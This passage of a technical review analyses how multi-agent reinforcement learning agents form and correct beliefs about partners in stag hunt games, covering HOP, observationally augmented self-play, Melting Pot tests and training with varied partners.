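| Every 600 steps, the pseudocode taken literally | 3 | 0.77 |

The literal reading gives 600 because the pseudocode requires the episode number times 30 to be a multiple of 200, which happens once every 20 episodes.

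Huang and colleagues' plot of HOP's beliefs among three hare hunters supports the first reading. They describe the beliefs at the start of each episode as forming a declining line. Three or nine updates would have produced long flat steps.

The version without the within-episode update provides better evidence, because it keeps its starting belief for the whole episode. If that belief were 0.57 for each partner, the agent would see a 92 per cent chance that at least one partner would join it at the stag. It would wait there until time ran out, and its score should be close to prosocial A3C's 0.06. It scored 0.34, so either the belief was updated about once per episode or it had little effect on the agent's behaviour. In both cases, a false belief about the partners can't explain much of the gap that remained at the end of the test.

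The other ablation gives a rough estimate of the effect of a wrong starting belief. Starting every episode at 0.5, when the correct value is 0, lowered the score by 0.05. Full HOP's shortfall is 0.64, so a starting belief still near 0.5 would account for only about 8 per cent of it. If the belief had already dropped to 0.04 or below, correcting the rest would gain almost nothing.

The false belief is an even less convincing explanation when there is one stag. There are four hares and four agents, so one hare remains after the three partners have each caught one and left. An agent that has wasted ten steps beside the stag still has 20 steps to catch that hare, and there are no partners left for it to have false beliefs about. Correcting the belief late should therefore do little harm, yet HOP missed the hare in about half of its episodes.

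HOP's networks are a more likely cause. The one that guides its search may still overvalue waiting at the stag, since it is updated only once every 200 steps, or at most 12 times during the test. The one that predicts partners' moves may not change at all. HOP retrains it only when a store of 5,000 records is full, and if the store started empty and gained one record per step, it would be less than half full at step 2,400. Direct-OM plans the same way as HOP and falls short by a similar amount, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

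Another possible explanation is the randomness in HOP's choices, which hurts it more when the prize is small. For an agent standing on a hare, hunting at once is worth 1, waiting a step is worth 0.95, and stepping off and back is worth about 0.90. According to the paper's text, HOP averages such values over its eight searches, but the formula adds them. The agent would hunt the hare under its feet 24 per cent of the time with averaging and 82 per cent with adding.

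Adding is the more likely reading, although averaging would explain many missed hares. In self-play, HOP used a setting that allowed even more randomness. With averaging, two agents standing on a stag would then have hunted it together at only about one step in ten, which is hard to reconcile with how well they did. If adding is the right reading, randomness explains fewer of the missed hares.

HOP also loses points when it correctly expects its partners to hunt stag. Among partners that always hunted stag, it scored 0.74 with one stag and 1.00 with two, so some of the shortfall with one stag must come from something other than a false belief, such as arriving too late to share the only catch.

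A measure from *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) could separate these causes. The paper tests language-model agents that share a kitchen with a partner whose skills they have to infer. The belief-action gap rate is the share of moments with a correct estimate of the partner's skill in which the agent still picks an outdated task or one that doesn't complement what the partner is doing. The paper also checks whether the agent switches to a complementary task within three steps of seeing its estimate contradicted.

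An experimenter could count the same thing for HOP, using only the steps where its belief in stag is below 0.07 for all three partners. Unlike a test that fixes the belief at zero, this would not require changing the agent.

### When a wrong belief changes the choice

Huang and colleagues also derive a condition for when an error in the belief matters. They use a two-player game in which the partner hunts stag with probability p and HOP acts as if the probability were p + e. HOP still makes the right choice when

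e(T + S − R − P) / (p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P)) < 1.

The numerator is −eD, where D = (R − T) + (P − S), and the denominator is D(p − p*). The condition therefore simplifies to

−e / (p − p*) < 1,

which holds whenever p and p + e lie on the same side of the belief threshold p*.

For a partner that never hunts stag, p is 0 and the error has to stay below p*. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent could put the partner's chance of hunting stag at 0.7 and still correctly hunt hare. In the simplified version of HOP's four-agent game, an error of 0.08 is enough to make the agent hunt stag. The low threshold makes stag attractive during self-play, but among hare hunters the agent must stop expecting stag hunting almost entirely before it correctly switches to hare.

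According to Huang and colleagues, the error comes from wrong inference about the partner and from sampling, because HOP plans with only eight draws of its partners' goals. With a belief of 0.04 in each of three partners, about 12 per cent of draws contain at least one stag hunter. Stag looks better than hare if two or more of the eight draws contain one, which happens 23 per cent of the time. By the end of the test, after 80 updates, the belief would be about 0.015 and stag would look better 5 per cent of the time. More draws would reduce the sampling error but require more computation. The error should also matter less after the partners' first few steps, when the within-episode update has pushed the belief down further.

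*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* seems to suggest the opposite, because misreading a partner mattered little in its stag hunt. Two players play 5,000 rounds, and noise sometimes flips a player's intended action. The study compares two kinds of agent. The first treats the partner's intention as hidden, so it can infer whether a hostile move was deliberate or a slip. It also has the advantage of access to the slip rate. The second treats every move as intended.

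In the prisoner's dilemma, inferring intentions helped the first kind of agent do better beside tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The agent also did better beside a copy of itself when noise flipped 5 per cent of actions. But between 10 and 15 per cent noise, mutual cooperation between two such agents fell to only a quarter of rounds. When a flipped action led one agent to retaliate, the other correctly read the retaliation as deliberate and retaliated too.

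In the stag hunt, the two kinds of agent did about equally well with all partners, and neither suddenly collapsed. According to the study, this is because T is below R, so there is no exploitative strategy to guard against, and mistaking a slip for a hostile move changes the best reply less.

That can't be the whole reason. In HOP's game, too, an agent does better to join a stag hunt than to take a hare while others hunt stag, yet a mistaken expectation could still leave it without a meal. The size of the loss doesn't explain the difference either. With the study's payoffs of R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had from hare, so it loses one point, the same as in the simplified version of HOP's game.

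The two cases differ in how far the partner's behaviour is from the threshold. In the noise study, the threshold p* is 1/2. If noise flips 10 per cent of its actions, a partner that always means to hunt stag will do so in 90 per cent of rounds. An agent would have to underestimate that rate by more than 0.4 before choosing hare by mistake. Taking moves at face value also does no harm here, because payoffs depend on what the partner does, not what it meant to do. In HOP's game with a hare-only partner, overestimating the partner's chance of hunting stag by 0.08 leads the agent to hunt stag by mistake.

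The noise study also had no partner that hunted only hare. Agents played with copies of themselves, with tit-for-tat, and with a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good payoff and otherwise switches. All of these can settle into hunting stag with a willing partner. The results therefore show that an agent can misread an occasional slip by such a partner without much harm, but they provide little evidence about an agent that firmly expects stag from a partner that never hunts it.

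In the prisoner's dilemma, the study did vary the agents' initial expectations, and the results fit the idea that beliefs matter most near the point where a decision flips. At 5 per cent noise, initial expectations made little difference, and the agents cooperated in 79 to 89 per cent of rounds. At 15 per cent noise, close to where cooperation collapsed, agents that initially expected reciprocity cooperated in 71 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent for those with no particular expectation and 14 per cent for those that expected defection.

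An agent from the noise study might adjust quickly if it met a hare-only partner after self-play, because it keeps a separate count of what the partner does after each joint outcome. After many rounds of successful hunting, its count for what follows a shared stag would be large and slow to change. But after the partner first took a hare, the agent would use its count for what follows a lone hunt, which would be nearly empty if noise was low. A few more hares would then be enough to change its estimate. HOP keeps only one number per partner between episodes, so it can't adjust this way.

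### Hand-made goals and learned types

HOP could correct its belief about hare hunters only because its designers had included hunting hare among the possible goals. Huang and colleagues list this as the method's first limitation, since someone has to define the goals for every new environment.

*Planning with Quantized Opponent Models* (Yu, Su and Lu) replaces hand-made goals with a small set of partner types that a neural network learns from data. Its belief updates and planning work much as they do in HOP.

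A learned catalogue of partner types poses a risk for a stag hunter trained in self-play that HOP avoids. If the data come only from partners that hunt stag, the catalogue may contain several kinds of stag hunter but no hare hunter. The agent would then mistake a hare-only partner for whichever stag hunter it most resembled, and further observation wouldn't correct the error.

The choice of training partners therefore matters even more when the agent learns the types itself. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents both with the partners they trained with and with entirely new ones, and varies how diverse the partners are. Its tests include a food-gathering game where two agents' interests partly conflict. The same design in a stag hunt could show whether training with a few hare hunters is enough for an agent to recognise a new one.

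## Foragers trained by self-play who meet a stag hunter

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and hunt hare when its partner is ready to hunt stag. In Huang and colleagues' one-stag game, the A3C agents that had learned to hunt hare did well among hare hunters but poorly among stag hunters.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) had already proposed a remedy in *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games*. After their 2017 paper on using prosocial rewards to get learners to hunt the stag, they studied how a newcomer can fit in with a group that has already settled on a way of playing. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they treated a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game, such as driving on the left or on the right. A newcomer that trains on its own may learn the wrong one. Their method, observationally augmented self-play (OSP), adds a small sample of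 the group's behaviour to the newcomer's training.

### A grid where self-play never finds the stag

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested OSP on a traffic game, a language game and a stag hunt. The stag hunt enlarges their earlier grid to eight squares on each side. A plant is still worth 1 point and a joint catch still earns each agent 5, but an agent that steps on the stag alone now earns nothing instead of losing points. Whatever an agent steps on reappears elsewhere, and a game lasts 100 rounds.

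Agents that learned independently settled on plants in every run, although plants are probably not the safer choice in this game. Two random squares on the grid are a little over five moves apart on average, so if the stag stays where it appears, two hunters that travel together could catch about 19 stags in a game and earn about 95 points each. A forager that walks to the nearer plant needs about four moves each time and earns about 25 points. A lone stag hunter earns 0. Hunting stag therefore earns more on average if the partner's chance of hunting stag is above about 0.26. That threshold rises to about 0.4 if the hunters catch only two thirds as many stags.

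As on the smaller grids, the difficulty comes early in training, when agents rarely meet on the stag. If their positions are random, an agent that steps on the stag finds another agent there one time in 64, so the step earns about 0.08 points on average, compared with 1 for a plant.

Self-play on the original game therefore couldn't produce a stag hunter to test newcomers with. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one by changing the rewards, making plants worth 0 and hunting alone worth 0.1. The small reward drew agents to the stag, where they could meet by chance and discover that catching it together earned 5 points. The researchers trained 40 replicates this way, then used the hunters as partners in the original game.

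A forager trained by ordinary self-play failed to join these hunters. It had no partner model to correct, and its policy depended only on its current observation, so it couldn't use what its partner had done earlier in the game. It acted as if its partner would never hunt, which had been true of its training partner.

### Self-play with a few observations

OSP starts with a record of the existing group's play, in which each observation pairs a state of the game with the action an agent took there. Lerer and Peysakhovich sampled the observations at regular intervals from games between the hunters. The newcomer then trains by self-play in the original game, with the true rewards, but every update also makes the observed actions more likely in the observed states.

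Written as a quantity for agent i to maximise, the combined objective is

Jᵢ = Vᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s).

Vᵢ is the agent's expected reward when it follows policy πᵢ and its training partner follows πⱼ. The sum runs over the observations of agent i's role, and πᵢ(a | s) is the agent's probability of taking the observed action a in state s. The logarithm is 0 if the agent is certain to take that action, −0.7 if it does so half the time and −4.6 if it does so one time in 100. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts. The plus sign in the published formula must be an error, because the first term is labelled a loss.

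Lerer and Peysakhovich set λ to 1. A permanent penalty could make training settle at points that are not equilibria of the original game, so in principle λ should shrink to zero during training. Shrinking it made little difference in their games. The best weight may vary from game to game. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which steers self-play towards human data, suggests that too strong a pull may keep a policy from generalising, while agents trained without any pull drift away from human conventions.

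The 2019 conference version, *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self Play*, plots payoff curves for twelve sample sizes, from 0 to 2,048 observations per agent, but gives no exact figures. With moderate amounts of data, the newcomer often learned to hunt, and it then earned almost as much with the test partner as hunters that had trained together earned with each other. Agents that imitated the same observations without self-play did poorly.

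OSP also beat what Lerer and Peysakhovich call centralised self-play, in which agents are tested with the partners they trained with. Such agents share a convention, which makes them the standard to aim for in the traffic game, but in the stag hunt their convention is to pick plants. OSP's advantage therefore came from reaching a better equilibrium with a partner that was already hunting. The centralised agents had no stag hunter to join, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

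### Why a small sample can be enough

The two agents, two plants and stag can be arranged in about half a billion ways. An agent that only imitates has to infer from its sample what to do in all of them. With OSP, the agent learns from rewards how to move and what to catch, so it needs the observations only to steer learning into the right basin of attraction.

The two-by-two game shows how strong this push can be. With R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −2, a single observation of stag hunting changes the slope for agent 1 to

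4(θ₂ − 3/4) + λ/θ₁,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag. If both are 1/2, the payoffs contribute −1 and the observation contributes 2λ. With λ = 1 the slope is positive, so both agents learn to hunt stag more often. Whenever λ is above 9/16, every starting point leads to stag, compared with one in eight without the observation. Once both agents hunt stag, the penalty can be dropped, because the payoffs alone now favour stag.

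Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a theorem about larger games in which, as in the two-by-two stag hunt, a partner's move towards an equilibrium never makes the agent's own best reply move away from it. Suppose an agent starts with some policy and replaces its actions in the observed states with the observed ones. If the starting policy was already in that equilibrium's basin, it stays there. In at least one state, an observation also moves some starting policy from outside the basin into it. This is because a policy outside the basin can be changed into the equilibrium policy one state at a time, and one of those changes must bring it into the basin.

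The theorem doesn't give the chance that a small sample contains such a state. As Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, the theorem also covers only agents that copy the observations at the start. The agents in the experiments kept using the observations throughout training.

In the traffic game, two observations of each of the ten drivers were enough to determine which side of the road the agents learned to use. Ordinary training there already produces both left-hand and right-hand driving, so a little data can decide between them. In the stag hunt, ordinary training strongly favours gathering plants, which may be why more data was needed. Some stag hunt observations are also uninformative, such as a step that brings a hunter closer to both the stag and a plant.

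### When the sample comes from the wrong group

OSP assumes that the newcomer will meet the group it observed, and that this group is playing an equilibrium. OSP seems to tolerate small violations of the second assumption, since it worked with test partners that had trained with worthless plants. These partners had no reason to pick a plant that lay directly on their way to the stag, although it would have earned them a point in the original game.

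Violating the first assumption is more serious. If the sample comes from stag hunters but the newcomer meets a hare-only partner, the newcomer hunts stag alone and, by the rough estimate above, earns nothing instead of about 25 points. Its policy is fixed and has no memory, so it never corrects the mistake. If the sample comes from foragers but the partner hunts stag, the newcomer forages, as it would have done without any observations. On this grid, observations can therefore change what the newcomer hunts only by turning a forager into a stag hunter, which replaces the risk of foraging beside a stag hunter with the risk of hunting stag alone.

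Tucker and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their extension of OSP, which also uses a record of the group's actions without the situations that prompted them. If this record is unrepresentative, the learner may adopt a different convention from the group's. They say this is easy to detect because performance in self-play suffers. Their three tests didn't include a stag hunt, where this warning sign could fail because a sample that wrongly suggests everyone hunts stag would raise the self-play score.

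A method that uses no observations of the partner still needs assumptions about it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), by Lerer, Peysakhovich and two colleagues, gives the agents no data about each other but assumes the partner has also trained to coordinate with strangers. A partner that has only ever hunted one animal doesn't fit that assumption.

An agent can also find out during the meeting what its partner can do. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents with some partners that follow a single convention and others that can adapt to several. The agents learn to test whether a partner will switch to a better convention. When conventions differed in value, this lowered returns by 0 to 5 per cent with fixed partners and raised them by 10 to 50 per cent with adaptable ones. In a matching game of 20 rounds, the agents spent three to six rounds testing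 a fixed partner.

Sriraman and colleagues didn't study a stag hunt, where an agent could lose more by testing its partner. An agent that can see its partner hunting stag doesn't need to test it. If the partner is hunting hare, each attempt to persuade it to switch loses P − S, or 3 with the payoffs above, and each later round in which both hunt stag gains R − P, or 1. In a 20-round game, three attempts would lose 9 and could gain 17 if the partner then switched for good, while six would lose 18 and could gain only 14.

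### Which mistake costs more

Suppose a share q of partners always hunt stag and the rest always hunt hare. Compared with the best reply to each partner, an agent that always hunts hare loses q(R − T) per round on average, and one that always hunts stag loses (1 − q)(P − S). The two losses are equal when q = p*, so the belief threshold for a single partner is also the share of stag hunters at which both strategies do equally well against a population of fixed partners.

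An experiment with people shows how much the payoffs matter. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2026) had 606 students play seven stag hunts in which taking hare paid K points whatever the partner did, with K between 20 and 60. Their formula for the size of stag's basin implies that a shared stag paid 70 and hunting stag alone paid 10. The table compares three of these games with the introductory example from Tang and colleagues and the rough estimate for the grid. The last two columns assume that 80 per cent of partners hunt stag.

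| Game | R − T | P − S | Break-even share of stag hunters | Average loss, always hare | Average loss, always stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, K = 20 | 50 | 10 | 17% | 40 | 2 |
| Gill and colleagues, K = 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 24 | 6 |
| Gill and colleagues, K = 60 | 10 | 50 | 83% | 8 | 10 |
| Tang and colleagues, S = −10 | 1 | 11 | 92% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Eight-by-eight grid, per game | about 70 | about 25 | about 26% | about 56 | about 5 |

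In the third and fourth games, an agent does better by foraging even when 80 per cent of its partners hunt stag. With K = 20, it should hunt stag even if only 20 per cent of them do.

The payoffs also affect how common each kind of partner is. In *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) analysed eight earlier experiments and a new one of their own. People hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, although their behaviour still varied widely. Among people, stag hunters therefore tend to be more common in games where foraging beside a stag hunter loses more payoff than hunting stag beside a forager.

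Learning agents do not always settle on the risk-dominant action. On the eight-by-eight grid, stag is probably risk-dominant, yet every pair of independent learners foraged. A newcomer should forage if it will meet only agents like these, and hunt if it will meet the specially trained hunters.

A designer who doesn't know what mix of partners an agent will meet has to guess it when choosing training partners. Sriraman and colleagues give every convention equal weight, however often it arises in training. In a matching game with an unbalanced training population, this improved returns by up to 40 per cent, but their test partners were also evenly spread across conventions. In a stag hunt, an agent that can't tell its partners apart would learn from equal weighting to hunt stag whenever p* is below 1/2, even if nearly all the partners it later met hunted hare.

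These comparisons assume that the agent never changes its policy. If it keeps learning by policy gradient, it corrects the mistake with the larger loss faster, because the slope is proportional to the loss. In the earlier example with S = −2, a stag hunter beside a hare-only partner took about 3,400 updates to fall from 99.9 to 50 per cent stag. With the same settings, a forager beside a committed stag hunter needs about 10,100 updates to fall from 99.9 to 50 per cent hare. With one update per round, each loses about 10,000 points in total along the way. The difference between R − T and P − S therefore matters most when policies are fixed or meetings are too short for the agent to finish learning.

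## Melting Pot: trained groups tested with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a DeepMind benchmark, tests agents with fixed policies in short meetings with partners they know nothing about. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars must cope with human drivers and rival makes as well as with one another.

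A group of agents first trains together in a simulated world, by any method. The testers then place some of its members in the same world with background agents they have never met. The trained agents are the minority in a visitor test and the majority in a resident test. The group's score is the average reward of its own members. The agents' networks have memory, so a well-trained agent can still react to what its partners do.

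### Committing to stag or hare

In the game Stag Hunt in the Matrix, eight players walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for stag, and red ones, which stand for hare. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive payoffs that depend on what the two are carrying. The payoffs are R = 4, T = P = 2 and S = 0, so p* = 1/2.

Players can also carry a mixture. If a share x of a player's resources is stag, it counts as hunting stag with probability x. Against a partner with a share y, it receives

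2 + 2x(2y − 1).

A player therefore gets a higher reward by carrying more stag if more than half of its partner's resources are stag. Players can't see each other's inventories, so they have to watch what others pick up. A player can also infer what its partner was carrying from the reward for an encounter, unless it had only hares itself, because it then gets 2 whatever the partner carries.

After each encounter, the player with the smaller reward leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the rewards are equal, the player that fired the beam stays. When the players' shares of stag are x and y, their rewards differ by 2(y − x), so the player with the larger share always leaves. For example, if a player with four stags and a hare meets a player with five stags, the first gets 3.6 and the second gets 3.2 and has to leave. Selfish agents therefore have a reason to carry slightly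 less stag than their partners, which could push a whole group towards hare.

This rule raises the belief threshold for players that carry only one animal. If a player loses v points by leaving and each player is equally likely to fire first, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + v/8. The selfish groups earned about 30 points per episode, so 200 steps were worth about 6 points to them. At v = 6, hare is the better choice whatever the partner does.

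The real absence was probably shorter than 200 steps, because an absence that long would let each player leave at most five times and limit the average score to 40, and one group averaged 41.6. But even an absence of 100 steps would put the threshold near 0.9, so for selfish agents the game as a whole was close to a prisoner's dilemma, even though its payoff table describes a stag hunt.

### Four tests and the beliefs they expose

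One of the 2021 tests places a single trained agent among seven stag hunters. Leibo and colleagues say the agent should hunt stag too. The test detects an agent that expects others to hunt hare, as it might if its training group had settled on hare.

Another test places the agent among seven hare hunters, where it should hunt hare too. This exposes a flaw in stag hunters trained through self-play, which learn to act as if others will also hunt stag. An agent that carries only stag earns nothing from partners that carry only hares, however many it meets.

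In a third test, two trained agents join six background agents, each of which hunts stag until a partner hunts hare, and then hunts hare with everyone. The trained agents should hunt stag throughout. The test exposes two mistakes: expecting partners to hunt hare, and believing that one's own choice won't affect what others do later. An agent that expects hare and so hunts it will soon meet hare hunters, which appears to confirm its belief. According to the payoff table, it loses 2 points the first time it hunts hare and up to 2 more in every later encounter. Hare hunting can also spread among the background agents, because one that has switched to hare will make the next one it meets switch too.

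The last test fills all eight places with copies of one trained agent, with no background agents, to show what happens if everyone behaves alike. Stag hunters should do best, as long as they don't collect more stag than they need and leave too little for the others. The test can expose an agent that relies on others to behave differently from itself, for example by leaving it enough stag. But it can't show whether a stag hunter wrongly expects other agents to hunt stag, because its copies all do.

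### Scores from 2021 and 2022

Leibo and colleagues trained groups with three algorithms. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose methods, while OPRE is designed for games with several players and learns a set of broad strategies for responding to others. They also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm on the group's average reward. The table gives the average reward per agent in each test.

| Test | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial V-MPO | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
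|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training group | 29.8 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 41.6 | – | 1.2 |
| Among stag hunters | 34.2 | 29.8 | 34.1 | 20.9 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Among hare hunters | 28.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| Stag until someone hunts hare | 39.3 | 33.0 | 40.4 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.7 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
| Copies of one agent | 28.5 | 25.2 | 27.2 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 32.1 | – | 1.3 |

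The "exploiter" here is an agent trained on the test itself, with the same background agents. The term doesn't refer to a partner that hunts hare. The exploiter's score shows roughly what a well-prepared agent could earn, and the random agent's score gives a rough lower limit.

Prosocial OPRE scored best in training but worst when placed among hare hunters, where it earned little more than an agent acting at random. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

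That can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial agents also did worse than the selfish ones among stag hunters, where there were no defectors. Comparing each group's score among hare hunters with its own score among stag hunters gives a fairer measure of the harm from expecting stag. The prosocial groups kept between 15 and 32 per cent of their reward, and the selfish groups kept between 70 and 84 per cent, so expecting stag still did real harm.

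The rule about leaving may explain this. When a group shares all its rewards, an agent loses little if it has to leave instead of its partner, so it has little reason to learn to fire first. Among strangers, such an agent then spends much of the episode out of the game. Some agents may also have learned to let others do the work, a known problem with shared rewards. Prosocial A3C and prosocial OPRE both lost about a quarter of their training score when all eight players were copies of one agent, which suggests that some members of those groups had depended on the others.

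The selfish agents probably carried mostly hares. Their A3C version earned almost the same with hare hunters as in its own group, as we'd expect if its training partners had hunted hare too. If so, its good score with hare hunters is weak evidence that it could tell one kind of partner from another. Each algorithm had only one training run on this game, so small differences between the groups mean little.

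*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 worlds and 250 tests. The eight-player stag hunt now had eight tests, and a new two-player version had ten. In one new test, the partner hunts stag for a while and then switches to hare, which shows whether an agent is slow to stop expecting stag.

Another new test shows that an accurate record of what a partner has done isn't always enough. The partner hunts hare until the agent punishes it, and from then on it copies the agent's last choice. To get it to hunt stag, the agent must then hunt stag alone once, which loses 2 points under the payoff table. Each joint hunt that follows gains 2 points, so the agent is ahead after the second. An agent that expected its partner to keep hunting hare would never try this.

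Prosocial agents did badly at the stag hunt in 2021 but were among the best at it in Agapiou and colleagues' later evaluation. The cause is unclear because Agapiou and colleagues had changed the networks, the training settings and the tests. The new tests may explain part of the improvement. In 2021, hare was the right choice in one of the three tests with background agents, but in the new eight-player version only one of eight tests placed the trained agent entirely among hare hunters. An agent that always expects others to hunt stag can therefore get a good average score while failing the all-hare test, which was designed to detect such agents.

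*Beyond the high score* (2025) found a similar problem with averages when it analysed entries to a Melting Pot contest. The top entries were more likely to score well in tests that required no prosocial ability. The contest didn't include a stag hunt.

### Training with partners who want different things

If self-play shows an agent only one kind of partner, an obvious remedy is to train it with several. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried this in the two-player stag hunt. They first trained four agents that differed in how much they cared about their partner's reward. Each agent learned from

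r cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

where r is its own reward, r̄ is its partner's, and θ is an angle that sets the balance between them. The table shows the four angles and the belief threshold that each implies for this game's payoffs.

| Angle θ | Weight on own reward | Weight on partner's reward | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 0.97 | −0.26 | 0.68 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

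An agent at −15° gains when its partner loses, so it hunts stag only if it is fairly sure its partner will too. An agent at 75° needs only an 11 per cent chance that its partner will hunt stag. Consistent with these thresholds, the four agents learned clearly different behaviour. Four selfish agents trained for comparison all learned to hunt hare.

Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained new, selfish ones to do as well as possible with them. They tested the resulting agents with the ten partners of the two-player Melting Pot stag hunt. In each test, the best agent scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The table lists the name of each column in their results, what it refers to, and its average score over the ten tests.

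| Name in the study | What the agent trained with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BR(SVO) | The four agents with varied preferences | 0.876 |
| FCP(SVO) | The same four, plus earlier versions of each | 0.830 |
| BR(selfish-baseline) | The four selfish agents | 0.856 |
| FCP(selfish-baseline) | The same selfish agents, plus earlier versions of each | 0.847 |
| selfish-baseline | One another and copies of themselves | 0.850 |
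| random | Nothing; it acts at random | 0.000 |
| exploiter | The test partner itself | 0.988 |

Training with varied partners gave the best score apart from the exploiter's, but only by 0.02. The averages come from three training runs and are reported without margins of error, so chance could explain the difference. Adding earlier versions of the varied partners made the result worse.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the training worked. Those trained with varied partners tended to hunt stag with stag hunters and hare with hare hunters. Those trained with selfish partners hunted hare with everyone. Madhushani and colleagues suggest that the first group lost nothing when it occasionally hunted stag with a hare hunter, because both choices earn the same with such a partner. But in their payoff table, stag earns 0 in that case and hare earns 2.

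Hunting hare with everyone scored a surprisingly high 0.856, given that stag was the right choice in at least half of the tests. One likely reason is that players start with one resource of each kind and lose time collecting more. Each player gets 3.22 if both collect five stags before they meet, and 2 if they fire at each other straight away, so collecting is worthwhile only if it lengthens the time between encounters by less than 61 per cent. The exploiters may also have failed to discover stag in some tests, which would make the reference score too low. In either case, the small gap in scores is weak evidence of how well the agents recognised their partners.

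### When it pays to identify a partner

If a share q of an agent's partners hunt stag, then compared with knowing each partner's choice in advance, the agent loses an average of q(R − T) per encounter by always hunting hare and (1 − q)(P − S) by always hunting stag. The agent therefore gains the smaller of these two amounts from knowing its partner's choice. With Melting Pot's payoffs, this gain is 1 point per encounter when q is one half, 0.1 when q is 0.95, and zero when every partner hunts stag. Learning to recognise hare hunters is thus most useful when half the partners hunt stag and half hunt hare.

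An even mixture of partners also lets an agent identify its partner's type without lowering its expected reward. If a stranger is equally likely to carry only stag or only hare, the agent expects 2 points from the first encounter whatever it carries itself. If it carries some stag, it can infer from its reward which kind of partner it has met and choose correctly for the rest of the episode.

Variety among training partners doesn't help if the same choice is best with all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Madhushani and colleagues found that each of their varied agents either always cooperated or always defected. Defecting is the best reply to both, so the new agents learned to defect with everyone and didn't need to tell partners apart. Telling them apart would be useful in that game only if some training partners reacted to what the agent does.

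Weis and colleagues provided such partners in their February 2026 study, whose evidence comes only from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. By the end of training, the agents found the best reply to such a strategy within a single episode without changing their network weights. This in-context learning does the same job as HOP's explicit belief updates but without a separate partner model.

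Weis and colleagues then studied why these adaptable agents came to cooperate. They froze one and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

Only part of this should carry over to the stag hunt. An agent that trains with both stag and hare hunters should learn to identify them in the same way. But extortion works in the prisoner's dilemma because T is larger than R, so an agent earns most by defecting while its partner cooperates. In a stag hunt, an agent earns most when both hunt stag, so it gains nothing by extorting a partner that adapts and needs only to show that it will hunt stag itself.

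### Newer methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses Melting Pot to test agents with unfamiliar partners, though not always in the stag hunt. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent in Melting Pot and two other benchmarks, where both the task and the other agents are new to it. The agent stores examples of other agents' behaviour and uses them to generate the parameters of its own policy network. Across the three benchmarks, it adapted to new partners better than earlier methods did. However, because the game and the partners change together, a low score could mean that the agent misread its partner or didn't understand the game.

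The method also treats other agents as either teammates or opponents, and retrieves successful behaviour from teammates and unsuccessful behaviour from opponents. A hare-only partner fits neither description well, since it neither helps a stag hunter nor competes with it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) avoids this division by predicting what an unfamiliar partner intends to do. Its method outperformed the comparison methods in Melting Pot's two-player mining game when tested with three background partners that the agent hadn't trained with.

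Language models offer a different way to form beliefs about a partner. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that writes hypotheses about its partner's strategy in ordinary language and scores them by how well they predict the partner's actions. It did better than earlier language-model agents in most tests across four Melting Pot games, which did not include the stag hunt.

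Its scoring rule would quickly correct a false expectation of stag. After each prediction, the hypothesis's value V moves 30 per cent of the way towards 1 if the prediction was right, or towards −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row from a starting value of 0. Even if "this partner hunts stag" has a V of almost 1, V falls to about 0.4 when the partner chooses hare once. HOP needed about 50 episodes to correct its starting belief. Correcting so quickly could be a disadvantage with a reliable partner that occasionally slips, but two more correct predictions would restore the hypothesis.

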